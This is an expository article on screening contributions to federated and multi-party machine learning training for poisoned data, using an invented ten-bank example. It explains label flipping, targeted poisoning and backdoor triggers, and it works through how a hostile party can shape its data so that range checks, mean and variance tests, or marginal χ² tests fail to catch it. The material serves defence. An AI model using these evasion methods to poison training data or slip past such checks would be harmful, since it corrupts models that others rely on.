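# Distributional tests for detecting poisoned contributions in federated training

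## Joint training on private data and how a contribution can be poisoned

Federated training fits one machine learning model to data that several organisations or devices hold and do not show each other. Google has used it for next-word prediction on Android phones, and *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also mentions hospitals that train on medical records and banks that train fraud detectors. Each participant is called a party, and what it supplies is its contribution. Because parties cannot inspect each other's contributions, any of them can supply wrong records, by accident or on purpose, and the finished model will learn from them. Poisoning means supplying data or model updates chosen to damage the model or to change its behaviour on chosen inputs. One way to look for poisoning is a distributional test, which checks statistically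 whether a dataset has the same distribution as a reference.

*Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) distinguishes cross-device training, where the parties are mostly phones and can number in the millions, from cross-silo training, where they are companies or other organisations and usually number no more than about a hundred.

The running example is an invented cross-silo case in which ten banks want a model that predicts whether a customer will accept a financial product offered by telephone. Each bank brings 20,000 records, which list the customer's age, job, education and marital status, and whether they accepted the offer. Nine of the banks are honest and one is hostile. Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues (2023) used a similar case in *HOLMES* to try out their protocol for running distributional tests on private data. They took a real dataset of 41,188 telemarketing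 records and imagined up to ten mutually distrustful banks, each with that many records.

### Sending updates or loading data

In standard federated learning the records stay where they are. A central server sends the parameters of a starting model to the parties, each party trains the model on its own data, and each returns its new parameters, or the change in them, which is its model update. The server then averages what it receives. In the rule given by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses*, larger datasets count for more:

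new global model = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) · θᵢ

Here θᵢ stands for the parameters from party i, nᵢ for the number of records it holds and N for the total number of records across all parties. With ten banks that hold the same number of records, every weight is 1/10. The server sends the average back, and the cycle repeats until training meets a stopping condition.

In multi-party training, the parties hand over their datasets in a form that nobody can read. They usually do this with secure multi-party computation (MPC), cryptography that lets parties compute a result on combined data without revealing their inputs. Many MPC systems use secret sharing. Suppose a bank wants to hide the age 47. It draws a random number between 0 and 99, say 81, and gives 81 to one server and 66 to another. The shares add up to 147, whose last two digits are the age, but either share alone is only a random number. The servers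 can add hidden values by adding their shares, and they can multiply them if they also exchange some messages. These two operations are enough to build a whole training run. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical setup as possibly many data owners and a small number of servers that do the computing.

The names do not always follow this division. Google's older system for phones collected model updates. Daly and colleagues describe a newer one that collects encrypted training data and decrypts it only inside trusted execution environments, which are server hardware that shields its memory from the operator and lets outsiders verify which program is running. Google still calls this federated learning, but for screening it belongs with multi-party training because the server receives a dataset.

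A zero-knowledge proof, a related cryptographic tool, proves that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, a bank could prove that every age in its file lies between 18 and 100. Zero-knowledge proofs are suited to claims like this about one party's file, which make up much of screening. MPC is more useful when a computation combines several parties' data.

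### Why privacy shields bad data as well

An analyst with all 200,000 records in one open file would have many ways to look for poisoned ones. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists several in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, including outlier detection, clustering, and leaving out any record that lowers the model's accuracy when added to the training set. Rose and colleagues point out that these methods do not carry over directly to private training, because they depend on inspecting the data in ways the privacy constraints rule out.

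The cryptography is not designed to stop poisoning. A secure MPC protocol computes the agreed function correctly and leaks nothing beyond the output, but it does not check the inputs. If the hostile bank loads 20,000 invented customers, the servers will train on them. Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) observe in *SafeNet* that the standard security definition for private training does not cover data owners with poisoned data. They attacked models trained under four MPC frameworks on five datasets. An attacker who controlled one of 20 data owners reached a success rate of 100% for a backdoor attack and above 83% for an attack on selected inputs, and neither attack was visible in the usual accuracy figures. Nobody screened the contributions, so these results do not show how well the attacks would work against distributional tests.

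Standard federated learning has a similar difficulty, because the server sees updates but not records. Many systems also use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates, so it cannot tell which party sent what. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, lists the inability to enforce well-formed inputs as one of the weaknesses of secure aggregation.

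The honest banks also face a legal risk. Chang and colleagues note that the European Union's data protection regulation makes organisations answerable for errors and discrimination in the models they use. A bank that joins the training takes on that liability for a model trained partly on nine files it has never seen.

### Accidents and attacks

Bad data is often accidental. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* mentions bugs in preprocessing pipelines, noisy labels and unreliable clients. Suppose one of the nine honest banks exports its table with the outcome column shifted down by one row. Every value in the file is legitimate, and the share of yes answers is almost exactly right, but each outcome is now matched to the wrong customer. A test may well detect this, but it cannot show whether the bank was careless or hostile.

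Deliberate poisoning varies with the attacker's goal. In *untargeted* poisoning, which NIST classes as an availability attack, the attacker wants the model to perform badly on everything. The simplest method is label flipping, in which the hostile bank swaps the yes and no labels. According to NIST, this can require poisoning a large percentage of records, and the damage usually shows up in ordinary performance measures, although by then the parties have already paid for the training.

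*Targeted* poisoning changes the predictions for a few chosen cases, or for one group, and leaves the other predictions unchanged. The hostile bank might label its divorced, retired customers as people who always refuse. If the joint model learns this, the other nine banks stop telephoning such customers and no longer compete with the hostile bank for them. NIST calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". An attack on a whole subpopulation needs only a small number of poisoned records, though the number grows with the size of the group.

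A *backdoor* ties a prediction to a trigger, a pattern the attacker adds to some training records and later to the inputs it wants the model to misjudge. In the bank data, a trigger could be a rare but valid combination of values, such as a widowed student aged 83, always with the outcome yes. The model behaves normally on all other records. NIST's definition requires the attacker to control inputs at the time of use as well as training data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes an exception, the semantic backdoor, where the trigger occurs naturally. For example, if a model classifies every green car as a bird, the attacker doesn't need to alter the photograph. This kind of backdoor is hard to distinguish from targeted poisoning, and the survey uses "targeted" for both.

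### What the attacker controls

The damage a poisoning attack can do depends partly on the attacker's share of the data. A single phone among millions has little effect, but a bank that is one of ten participants holds a tenth of the records. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* warns that a single client in a cross-silo setting could have an enormous effect.

The attacker also doesn't have to poison its whole file. Rose and colleagues write that stealthy attacks require controlling less than 1% of the training set. In the ten-bank pool, 1% is 2,000 records, so the hostile bank could leave 18,000 of its 20,000 records unchanged. If two banks colluded, each could submit 1,000 poisoned records, or one in twenty of its own. Rose and colleagues hold that a defender must expect this kind of spreading, because it makes each dataset look less suspicious.

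How the parties train together also limits what an attacker can do. In multi-party training, a party chooses its data once, before training starts, and the protocol then runs the training. An attacker is stronger in standard federated learning, where it can act in every round and adapt to what it sees of the model. It can also skip the training and send whatever numbers it likes, which NIST calls model poisoning.

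The attacker may also know the test. NIST counts attacks designed around a known defence among white-box attacks, in which the adversary has full knowledge of the system. Researchers study them to see how a defence performs in the worst case. That case is plausible for the ten banks, because the hostile bank takes part when they agree on the screening. Chang and colleagues have every party load its data before anyone reveals the tests, which stops a bank from tuning its file to a test it has just learned about. A bank could still prepare for a test that is easy to guess, such as a comparison of ages with census figures.

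### What a statistical test reports

A distributional test works like a test of whether a coin is fair. If a coin lands heads 61 times in 100 tosses, the *null hypothesis* is that nothing unusual is happening and the coin is fair. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as far from the expected one as the observed result, assuming the null hypothesis is true. Here, it is the probability of 61 or more heads, or 39 or fewer, which is about 0.035.

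The tester picks a *significance level*, commonly 0.05, before tossing the coin, then rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below that level. At 0.05, the tester rejects the coin with 61 heads as unfair. The level also caps the rate of *false alarms*, so over many trials at 0.05, the tester will reject a fair coin at most one time in twenty.

*Power* is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. It depends on how far the truth is from the null hypothesis and on the amount of data. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a test of fairness based on 100 tosses will reject with a probability of only about 0.46, while one based on 1,000 tosses will almost certainly reject. But if the coin lands heads 51% of the time, it will pass the 1,000-toss test about nine times in ten. A pass is therefore little evidence of honesty unless we know the test's power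 against the kind of cheating we are worried about.

The null hypothesis for a contribution is that the bank's file follows the same distribution as the reference. A false alarm casts suspicion on an honest bank, and Rose and colleagues note that a false accusation can have legal consequences for the data owner.

### Marginal and joint distributions

The test could compare marginal or joint distributions. The *marginal distribution* of a feature describes how its values are spread, ignoring all other features. For example, 30% of customers are over 60 and 25% are retired. The *joint distribution* describes how combinations of values are spread, including combinations with the outcome. In this example, 24% of customers are both over 60 and retired. The hostile bank could shuffle its job column at random, so that jobs are no longer related to ages.

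| Group of customers | Honest file | After shuffling the jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60, retired | 24% | 7.5% |
| Over 60, not retired | 6% | 22.5% |
| 60 or under, retired | 1% | 17.5% |
| 60 or under, not retired | 69% | 52.5% |

In both versions, 30% of people are over 60 and 25% are retired. A test that compares one feature at a time finds no difference, even though the joint distribution has changed greatly.

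*Total variation distance* puts a number on the change. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same event, and for a table like this one it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the cells:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Each of the four cells has moved by 16.5 percentage points, so the distance is 0.33. This is the largest difference between the two files in the probability of any event. It occurs for the event "over 60 and retired, or neither", which has probability 0.93 in the honest file and 0.60 in the shuffled one. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no values.

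By the same measure, an attacker can shift a distribution by at most the fraction of records it alters. A bank that alters 2,000 of its 20,000 records shifts the distribution of its own file by at most 0.10 and that of the 200,000 pooled records by at most 0.01.

### The screening task in order

The banks first run range checks, which test whether each value lies between fixed limits. These keep impossible entries, such as an age of 430, out of the training. Even a few such entries can distort the averages that some later tests use. The banks then compare each file's joint distribution with a reference, which may come from public statistics, a trusted sample or the other nine files pooled.

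They also need a threshold, preferably fixed before anyone sees a result. An honest bank in a seaside town has more pensioners than one in a university city, and with 20,000 records a test has enough power to reject an honest file over a difference of that sort. The threshold therefore has to allow some deviation from the reference, and the hostile bank can poison its file within the same allowance.

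Finally, they can leave a flagged file out of the training, or first ask the bank to check its export for an error such as a shifted column.

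## Checking each value against an allowed range

Range checks are the usual first defence against bad contributions. In their slides on HOLMES, Chang and colleagues call them the only technique previously available against malicious inputs. Before training, the ten banks would agree on limits for each column, such as 0 to 120 for age, and on permitted codes for job, education, marital status and outcome.

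Checking a readable file against these limits takes a few lines of code. In private training, the servers cannot read the values, so each bank has to prove that its values are within the limits.

### Proving that a hidden value lies within the limits

To prove that a hidden value x lies between a and b, a bank shows that x − a and b − x are both non-negative. These protocols usually calculate with remainders modulo a large prime p, so a negative number such as −5 becomes a very large positive one, p − 5. The bank therefore shows that both differences are small by writing each in k binary digits, or bits, which can only represent numbers from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1.

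For an upper limit of 120, seven bits are enough, since they reach 127. A customer aged 47 gives:

x − a = 47 − 0 = 47 = 32 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1

b − x = 120 − 47 = 73 = 64 + 8 + 1

The bank needs both lines. An age of 125 passes the first line because it fits into seven bits, but it fails the second because 120 − 125 is −5, which becomes p − 5 and does not fit. An age of −3 passes the second line, where the difference is 123, but fails the first.

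The bank supplies the bits in hidden form, and the verifiers check them in two steps. They first check that every supposed bit β satisfies β² − β = 0, which only 0 and 1 do. Without this check, the bank could enter 430 in the units place. They then multiply the bits by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and check that the total equals the difference. This second step adds little work because it needs no messages between the servers. The first takes one multiplication of hidden values per bit, or 14 per age. Chang and colleagues point out that checking bits supplied by the party is easier than computing them inside the protocol.

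Categorical values need a different encoding. The bank represents a customer's job as a row of 0s with a single 1 in the position for that job. It then proves that every number in the row is 0 or 1 and that the row adds up to 1.

### Prio and the Internet drafts

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) applied proofs of this kind to statistics that a few servers collect from many devices. One example is a count of the phones that have a certain app. Each phone should submit 0 or 1, split into shares. A developer who wants the app to look popular could submit shares of a million instead, and the servers would add them to the total without detecting the false value.

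Prio has the device do most of the checking work. The conditions for a valid submission are written as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed list of additions and multiplications. The device runs the circuit on its own value and numbers the multiplications from 1 to M. It constructs polynomials f and g such that f(t) and g(t) are the two inputs to multiplication t. It then sends the servers shares of the product h = f · g. Since h(t) is the result of multiplication t, the servers can get shares of every result without doing the multiplications themselves.

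A dishonest device could send a false h, so the servers compare h with f · g at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2M agree at no more than 2M points. Checking an age takes 14 multiplications, so a false h would go unnoticed at no more than 28 points, out of about 2⁶⁴ if p is that large.

According to Rust Digger, a catalogue of open-source software, the second version of Prio ran in Exposure Notifications Private Analytics, a system for statistics from Covid-19 exposure apps. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies its successor, Prio3, which halves the number of bits in a range check. For ages up to 120, Prio3 gives the seven bits the weights 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 57. These add up to 120, so no combination of bits can produce a total outside the range, and the second set of bits is unnecessary. Some ages have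 two encodings, which does no harm. For example, 60 is both 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 and 57 + 2 + 1.

This specification comes from the research counterpart of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets Internet standards. A companion IETF document, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), describes how devices and a pair of servers exchange the shares and proofs. Neither document was final in October 2026. The protocol was at draft 20 and its working group had reached consensus, but the IETF still listed it as needing another revision.

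The drafts assume that the servers compute the result correctly. Barnes and colleagues warn that a server can manipulate the total undetected by changing its own share. The assumption would therefore suit the ten banks poorly if they ran the servers themselves. HOLMES makes a weaker assumption, since it stays secure even if all but one of the parties collude and depart from the protocol.

### Norm bounds on model updates

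In standard federated learning, a contribution may consist of a million parameter changes, none of which has a natural limit like the human lifespan. The counterpart of a range check is a *norm bound*, a limit on the overall size of the update. For an update u = (u₁, …, u_d), two common measures of size are:

L∞ norm = maxⱼ |uⱼ|

L2 norm = √(u₁² + … + u_d²)

An L∞ bound is a range check on the change to each parameter, while an L2 bound limits the combined size of all the changes. A million changes of 0.01 each satisfy an L∞ bound of 0.01, but their L2 norm is 10.

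*RoFL* (2021) describes a system that enforces either bound on updates that the server cannot see. Each party commits to its parameters, which fixes their values without revealing them, and proves that each one lies in the permitted range. The Bulletproofs proof system combines these range proofs into a single proof of 2(log₂ b + log₂ ℓ) + 4 group elements, where b is the number of bits per parameter and ℓ is the number of parameters. With 32 bits and about a million parameters (2²⁰), the proof has 54 group elements, and doubling the number of parameters adds only two more. The computation needed to produce the proof still grows with the size of the model.

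For an L2 bound, the party keeps the range proofs and adds a proof that the sum of the squares is below a limit. Without the range proofs, the sum could pass p and start again from zero, which would make a huge update look small.

EIFFeL and ACORN also extend secure aggregation with checks on each update. Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) write in *SLVR* that systems built on zero-knowledge proofs support only simple conditions such as L2 and L∞ bounds. They describe EIFFeL as more flexible but say it needs public data to set its limits.

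*PINE*, by Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, presents a protocol that checks L2 bounds on secret-shared updates exactly, with little extra communication. Earlier protocols either needed much more communication or checked the bound only approximately. Chen and Patton (2025) described PINE in an Internet draft, *Private Inexpensive Norm Enforcement (PINE) VDAF*, which has expired. In *Prio L1 Bound Sum*, Thomson and Cook (2026) propose a Prio3 variant for another measure, the sum of a vector's components. Unlike the PINE draft, theirs belongs to an IETF working group.

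### The limit on one record or update

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh call a system robust if malicious clients can affect the result only by misreporting their own data. For an average, this strictly limits how much each record can change the result. If the system accepts only ages from 0 to 120, one age among 200,000 can change the pooled mean by at most 120/200,000, or 0.0006 years. Without this check, a single age of ten million would raise the mean by 50 years.

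In logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes, limits on a record's features also limit how far that record can move the model in one training step. Each record contributes (q − y)x to the gradient used in that step, where x is the record's features, y is its outcome (0 or 1) and q is the probability the model currently predicts. Since q − y always lies between −1 and 1, limiting x limits the contribution. In a neural network, the contribution also depends on the current parameters, so the same limits on x give a weaker guarantee.

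With ten equally weighted banks and a norm bound of B, the hostile bank's update can contribute at most B/10 to the average in each round. Without a bound, the bank could multiply its update by ten to cancel the effect of the averaging. But the bound applies to each round separately, so over 100 rounds, contributions in the same direction could add up to 10B if the other banks' updates did not pull the model back.

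The banks also have to control how much each party submits. A bank that submitted a million valid records instead of 20,000 would gain influence without breaking any range check. In standard federated learning, it could gain the same influence by overstating its number of records, which sets its weight in the average.

### A bank whose customers are all 119

A value inside the allowed range can still be false. In an example from Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, the servers accept a car's reported speed only if it is between 0 and 200 km/h. They reject a report of 100,000 km/h, but a faulty car can always report a wrong speed within the range. Geoghegan and colleagues therefore distinguish "validity" from "correctness". Their protocol does not try to prevent someone who spent 30 seconds on a task from reporting 60.

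One false speed matters little in a large total, but the hostile bank can misreport 20,000 ages at once. Suppose the honest banks' customers average 50 and the hostile bank enters 119 for every customer. All its values pass a check for 0 to 120, and the pooled mean becomes:

(180,000 × 50 + 20,000 × 119) / 200,000 = 56.9

If the honest mean is m, the allowed range runs from a to b, and a party holds a share s of the records, that party can move the pooled mean anywhere between (1 − s)m + sa and (1 − s)m + sb. With an honest mean of 50 and limits of 0 and 120, a party holding a tenth of the records can move the pooled mean anywhere between 45 and 57. Limits of 18 and 100 would narrow that interval to between 46.8 and 55, but the banks cannot tighten them much further without excluding real customers.

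Chang and colleagues suggest adding a condition on the mean, for example that it must be close to 50. The file of 119-year-olds would fail this test, but the hostile bank could still pass it by reporting half its customers as 18 and the other half as 82, which gives a mean of exactly 50. To catch that file, the banks would have to compare the whole distribution of ages with a reference.

Range checks offer even less protection for the outcome column, where the only permitted values are yes and no. If the hostile bank flips all 20,000 labels, every entry is still yes or no, so the column passes. The outcome column that the honest bank shifted down by one row also passes.

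### A retired widow aged 9

A range check tests one value at a time, so it also passes impossible combinations of permitted values. For example, the hostile bank could submit a record for a 9-year-old who is retired and widowed, because 9 lies between 0 and 120 and "retired" and "widowed" are both permitted codes.

The banks could respond with a cross-field rule, such as requiring retired customers to be at least 40. Let r be 1 for a retired customer and 0 for anyone else. A bank can easily prove on hidden data that the rule holds by showing that r · (x − 40) is non-negative, again by writing it in bits. The product is 0 for customers who are not retired, so their records pass, but it is −31 for the widow, so hers fails. Prio can enforce any public condition that a circuit can express, and the system in *RoFL* can also handle other conditions on updates.

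Thinking of all the rules is harder. The five columns in the example form 26 groups of two or more columns, and any of these groups could contain combinations that make no sense. In the telemarketing data that Chang and colleagues used, age, job, marital status and education alone give 37,500 possible combinations. That is too many to judge by hand, so analysts write rules for the nonsensical combinations they think of. For example, the rule about retirement rejects the widow aged 9 but not a divorced manager aged 11.

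If the hostile bank knows the rules, it can also write false records that satisfy all of them. It will normally know them, because a party has to know a rule to prove that its data meets it, although Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh describe a way to hide the rule from the client.

Stricter rules would not solve this, because unusual people exist. A minimum age of 40 for retirees, for example, would remove the true records of customers who retired at 35 after an injury. A rule can only allow or forbid a combination of values, but a poisoned file may differ from an honest one mainly in how often each combination occurs. After the hostile bank shuffles its job column, most of its records still describe people who could exist.

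### The case for range checks

Range checks are still worth running. They take a few multiplications per value, and the proof reveals only that the value is valid. They also need no reference distribution, because the banks can set the allowed values before seeing any records. They can take the limits for age from the human lifespan and the permitted codes from their own data format.

A range check does not penalize an honest bank for having unusual data. A seaside bank with many pensioners passes as easily as one in a university city, because each customer's age lies within the limits. The check involves no sampling error or significance level, so an honest bank with a correct file fails only if the banks have chosen the limits badly.

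The range check also catches many accidental errors. If a bank exports ages in months, every customer over the age of ten exceeds the limit of 120. A bank that enters 999 for a missing age fails too. If the banks prove separately for each column that its values are in range, a failure shows which column to repair.

Norm bounds are harder to set fairly. An honest bank with unusual customers may produce an unusually large update, and a bound based on typical updates would exclude it. Public data can help set the bound, but as Choi and colleagues note, such data may not exist, and its usefulness depends on how well it represents the parties.

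## Choosing a test for the joint distribution of features

Once a file has passed the range checks, the banks can test the distribution of its values. The tests range from comparing two averages to training a classifier to tell two datasets apart. The simple ones take little compute and are easy to explain to a bank that fails, but each measures only one or two numbers, and a hostile bank can adjust its file so that those numbers look normal.

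### Means and variances

The t-test compares the mean of one feature in two datasets. If a bank's N₁ records have mean x̄₁ and variance s₁², and the reference's N₂ records have mean x̄₂ and variance s₂², the statistic is:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)

The denominator is the standard error, which is roughly the difference chance alone would produce between the means of two samples with the same true mean. The z-test uses the same formula but with variances known in advance, and for files of 20,000 records the two tests give nearly the same result. Both assume that the records are independent.

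At a significance level of 0.05, a two-sided test rejects when t is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Chang and colleagues give a one-sided version, with a limit of 1.645 for large samples. It rejects only when the first mean is higher, so a bank that lowered its customers' ages in the data would pass.

Suppose ages in the honest files have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. When an honest-looking file is compared with the other nine pooled, the difference in means has a standard error of 0.11 years, so the t-test rejects a file whose mean is off by more than about 0.22 years. But the file that mixes 18- and 82-year-olds also has a mean of 50, so its t is exactly 0.

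The F-test compares variances:

F = s₁² / s₂²

For the file of 18s and 82s, F is 1,024/225, or 4.55, well above the limit of about 1.02 for samples this large. The F-test assumes that the feature is normally distributed. Incomes and call durations usually have long tails, which make their sample variances fluctuate more than the test allows for, so honest banks fail too often.

A hostile bank can match the variance as well. If half its customers are 35 and half are 65, the mean is 50, the standard deviation is 15, and the file passes both tests even though no customer is 50.

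### The histogram of one feature

Pearson's χ² test compares a whole histogram with a reference. The tester sorts the records into D buckets, counts the records Oⱼ in each, and works out the count Eⱼ that the reference predicts, which is the number of records times the reference probability of the bucket:

χ² = Σⱼ (Oⱼ − Eⱼ)² / Eⱼ

Larger counts fluctuate more, so dividing by Eⱼ puts the buckets on a common scale. The critical value depends on the *degrees of freedom*, the number of counts that can still vary once the total is fixed, which is D − 1 here. Chang and colleagues group ages into nine buckets, from 10–19 to 90–99, which gives 8 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 15.51 at the 0.05 level. If the expected count from the reference is 4,000 customers in their thirties and the file of 35s and 65s has 10,000, that bucket adds 6,000²/4,000 = 9,000 to the statistic.

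Chang and colleagues compared these tests on simulated data. They drew 40,000 values from a normal distribution, assigned half of them to a simulated attacker, and changed values in that half by 1, one record at a time. The χ² tests rejected after about 5% of the attacker's records had changed, the z-test and t-test after about 10%, and the F-test after about 13%. The comparison slightly favours χ², because its reference came from the whole original dataset, while the other tests used only the honest half. The attacker also changed records at random and did not try to preserve any statistic.

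The χ² test cannot detect a change within a bucket, such as changing a customer's age from 40 to 49. It also ignores the order of the buckets, so moving a customer from the thirties to the forties counts as much as moving one to the nineties, if the expected counts are equal. Its main weakness for screening is that it covers only one feature.

### Two tables with the same totals

Suppose we divide 1,000 customer records by age, into young and old, and by income, into low and high. Older customers tend to earn more in the honest table, but age and income are unrelated in the suspect table.

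| Group | Honest table | Suspect table | (O − E)² / E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, low income | 400 | 250 | 56.25 |
| Young, high income | 100 | 250 | 225 |
| Old, low income | 100 | 250 | 225 |
| Old, high income | 400 | 250 | 56.25 |

Every value is valid, so the range checks pass. Both tables contain 500 young and 500 old customers, and 500 low and 500 high incomes, so the χ² statistics for age and income are both 0. With the groups coded as 0 and 1, the means and variances agree too.

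The *multi-feature χ² test* applies Pearson's formula to the combinations of features. The four cells contribute a total of 562.5 to the statistic, compared with a critical value of 7.81 for 3 degrees of freedom.

This calculation treats the honest proportions as exact. If the honest table is itself a sample, its counts also fluctuate, and for two samples of equal size the formula becomes:

χ² = Σⱼ (Oⱼ − Rⱼ)² / (Oⱼ + Rⱼ)

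where Rⱼ is the reference's count. The statistic falls to 197.8, which is still about 25 times the critical value.

### Why the outcome has to be in the table

Suppose the banks test age, job, education and marital status together but leave out the outcome. A bank that flips all its labels then gets the same χ² as before, because it has not changed any of the tested columns.

A separate test of the outcome column would catch that crude attack. If 20% of customers accept the offer, the flipped file shows 80%. But the hostile bank can change outcomes in both directions so that the total stays the same. If its file includes 400 divorced, retired customers, of whom 120 accepted, it can change those 120 to no and change 120 other customers who refused to yes. The file still has 4,000 acceptances, and the table of the four features is unchanged.

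With the outcome as one of the coordinates, the change is visible:

| Group | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Divorced and retired, accepted | 120 | 0 |
| Divorced and retired, refused | 280 | 400 |
| All others, accepted | 3,880 | 4,000 |
| All others, refused | 15,720 | 15,600 |

The statistic is 176, again with a critical value of 7.81.

A bank can also test its own outcome column without any outside reference. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes how to test whether two variables are related by comparing the real pairs of values with pairs in which the second value has been shuffled. Any difference must come from the relationship between the two variables. If a bank runs this test on its features and outcomes and finds no difference, the outcomes carry no detectable information about the customers. One would expect this result from the honest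 bank whose outcome column slipped down by a row. The test only detects broken relationships, so it would not catch a file in which every label is flipped.

### More cells than customers

The table above worked because it singled out the group under attack, but the honest banks would not know which group that was. A table with a cell for every combination of buckets covers every group, but the number of cells is the product of the number of buckets in each feature, so it grows quickly as features are added. In the telemarketing data, age, job, marital status and education give 37,500 combinations, and including the outcome doubles that to 75,000.

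A bank with 20,000 records averages 0.53 records per cell in the smaller table and 0.27 in the larger. Most cells have expected counts far below that, because real customers cluster in common combinations. Pearson's critical values assume that each count is large enough to be roughly normally distributed, and a common rule of thumb is an expected count of at least five.

A cell with an expected count of 0.001 is nearly always empty, in which case it adds 0.001 to the statistic. If one real customer falls into it, it adds 998. With 37,500 cells, the usual critical value is only about 450 above the statistic's average, so a single unusual customer can make an honest bank fail the test. If the reference contains no such customer, the expected count is 0 and the formula divides by zero.

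Sparse tables also make attacks harder to detect. For an honest file, the average of Pearson's statistic is one less than the number of cells, and with 75,000 cells its standard deviation is at least 387. If the changes are spread evenly over the finer cells, the relabelled customers still add only about 176 to the statistic, which is less than half a standard deviation.

### Coarser buckets and a different statistic

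The simplest remedy is to merge buckets. Three age bands, four job groups, three marital statuses and two outcomes make 72 cells, with an average of 278 records each. Pearson's test works well on such a table, but it can't detect changes within a merged cell. If divorced and widowed customers share a bucket, the hostile bank can turn divorced customers' acceptances into refusals and offset this by turning as many widowed customers' refusals into acceptances.

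The banks could also test many small tables, such as one for each of the ten pairs of five columns. These tables have few cells, but they miss patterns that appear only when three columns are considered together, and each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm.

Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016), in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*, study an *unnormalised* χ² statistic, which leaves out the division:

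T = Σⱼ (Oⱼ − Eⱼ)²

In the example with age and income, T is 4 × 150² = 90,000, while its average over honest samples of 1,000 would be 660. A lone customer in a cell with an expected count of 0.001 now adds about 1 instead of 998. Chang and colleagues use this statistic in HOLMES because division is resource-intensive in private computation, and they compress the table before computing T.

The critical value is harder to find because it depends on the probability of every cell. Arias-Castro and colleagues derive one but call such values unreliable in practice. They recommend simulation instead or, for two samples, permutation.

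Leaving out the division also gives small groups less weight. For the 120 relabelled customers in the four-cell table, T is 57,600, a little over twice its critical value of about 25,000, whereas Pearson's statistic is more than 22 times its critical value. The unnormalised version is safer in a sparse table, but it is less sensitive to an attack on a small subpopulation.

Arias-Castro and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every test. It concerns the hardest differences to detect, and it assumes continuous features with reasonably smooth distributions. Under a basic smoothness condition, halving the smallest detectable difference takes 16 times as many records with four features and 128 times as many with ten. Their χ² test reaches this limit up to a constant factor if the buckets have the right width, and a version that tries several widths comes close without knowing the right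 one. More elaborate methods can therefore do better on particular kinds of difference but not on all of them. If the data vary in fewer ways than the number of columns suggests, the increase depends on that smaller number, so fewer records are needed.

### Comparing records by similarity

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, avoid buckets altogether. Their test uses a *kernel*, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two records are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

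k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the average similarity within each dataset with the average similarity between them:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent records from the first distribution, and y and y′ are independent records from the second. If the distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is 0.

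For a simple example, let the kernel k be 1 if two customers belong to the same cell of the age and income table and 0 otherwise. Two customers from the honest table match with probability 0.34, two from the suspect table with probability 0.25, and one from each with probability 0.25. MMD² is therefore 0.34 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.09, which equals the unnormalised χ² statistic, 90,000, divided by 1,000². A Gaussian kernel also counts near matches, so it treats customers aged 40 and 41 as nearly the same, even if there are few customers of either age.

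The kernel determines what the test can detect. If k counts the features on which two customers agree, all three averages are 1, MMD² is 0, and the suspect table passes. With any kernel that adds up the similarities of separate features, MMD depends only on the marginal distributions. The Gaussian kernel multiplies the similarities, so it is sensitive to combinations of features. Gretton and colleagues show that with a Gaussian kernel, MMD is 0 only if the distributions are identical. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, MMD cannot separate distributions that share a mean and variance but differ in shape, so the file of 35s and 65s would pass again.

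The banks also have to put the features on comparable scales. If income is in euros and age in years, differences in income will outweigh differences in the other features. For categorical features such as job, they can give each match a 1 and each mismatch a smaller number, then multiply these numbers across the features.

#### Setting the threshold by permutation

No standard table gives the critical value of MMD, so testers usually estimate it from the data. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, set out the usual procedure:

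1. Compute MMD between the bank's file and the reference.
2. Pool the two sets of records, shuffle them, and split them into two new sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute MMD between the new sets.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times, and reject the file if its real MMD exceeds a fraction 1 − α of the shuffled values, where α is the significance level.

If the file and the reference follow the same distribution, swapping the file and reference labels between records makes no difference, so the statistic computed with the real labels should look like one computed with shuffled labels. The same procedure works for the χ² statistics in sparse tables.

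The test requires independent records. Gao and colleagues found that false alarms rose above the chosen level when a dataset contained several altered versions of the same image. They corrected the error rate with the *wild bootstrap*, a resampling method that allows for dependence. An honest bank that records a separate row for each call to a customer has a similar problem, because its 20,000 rows hold less information than rows from 20,000 different customers would. The banks might find it easier to keep one row per customer.

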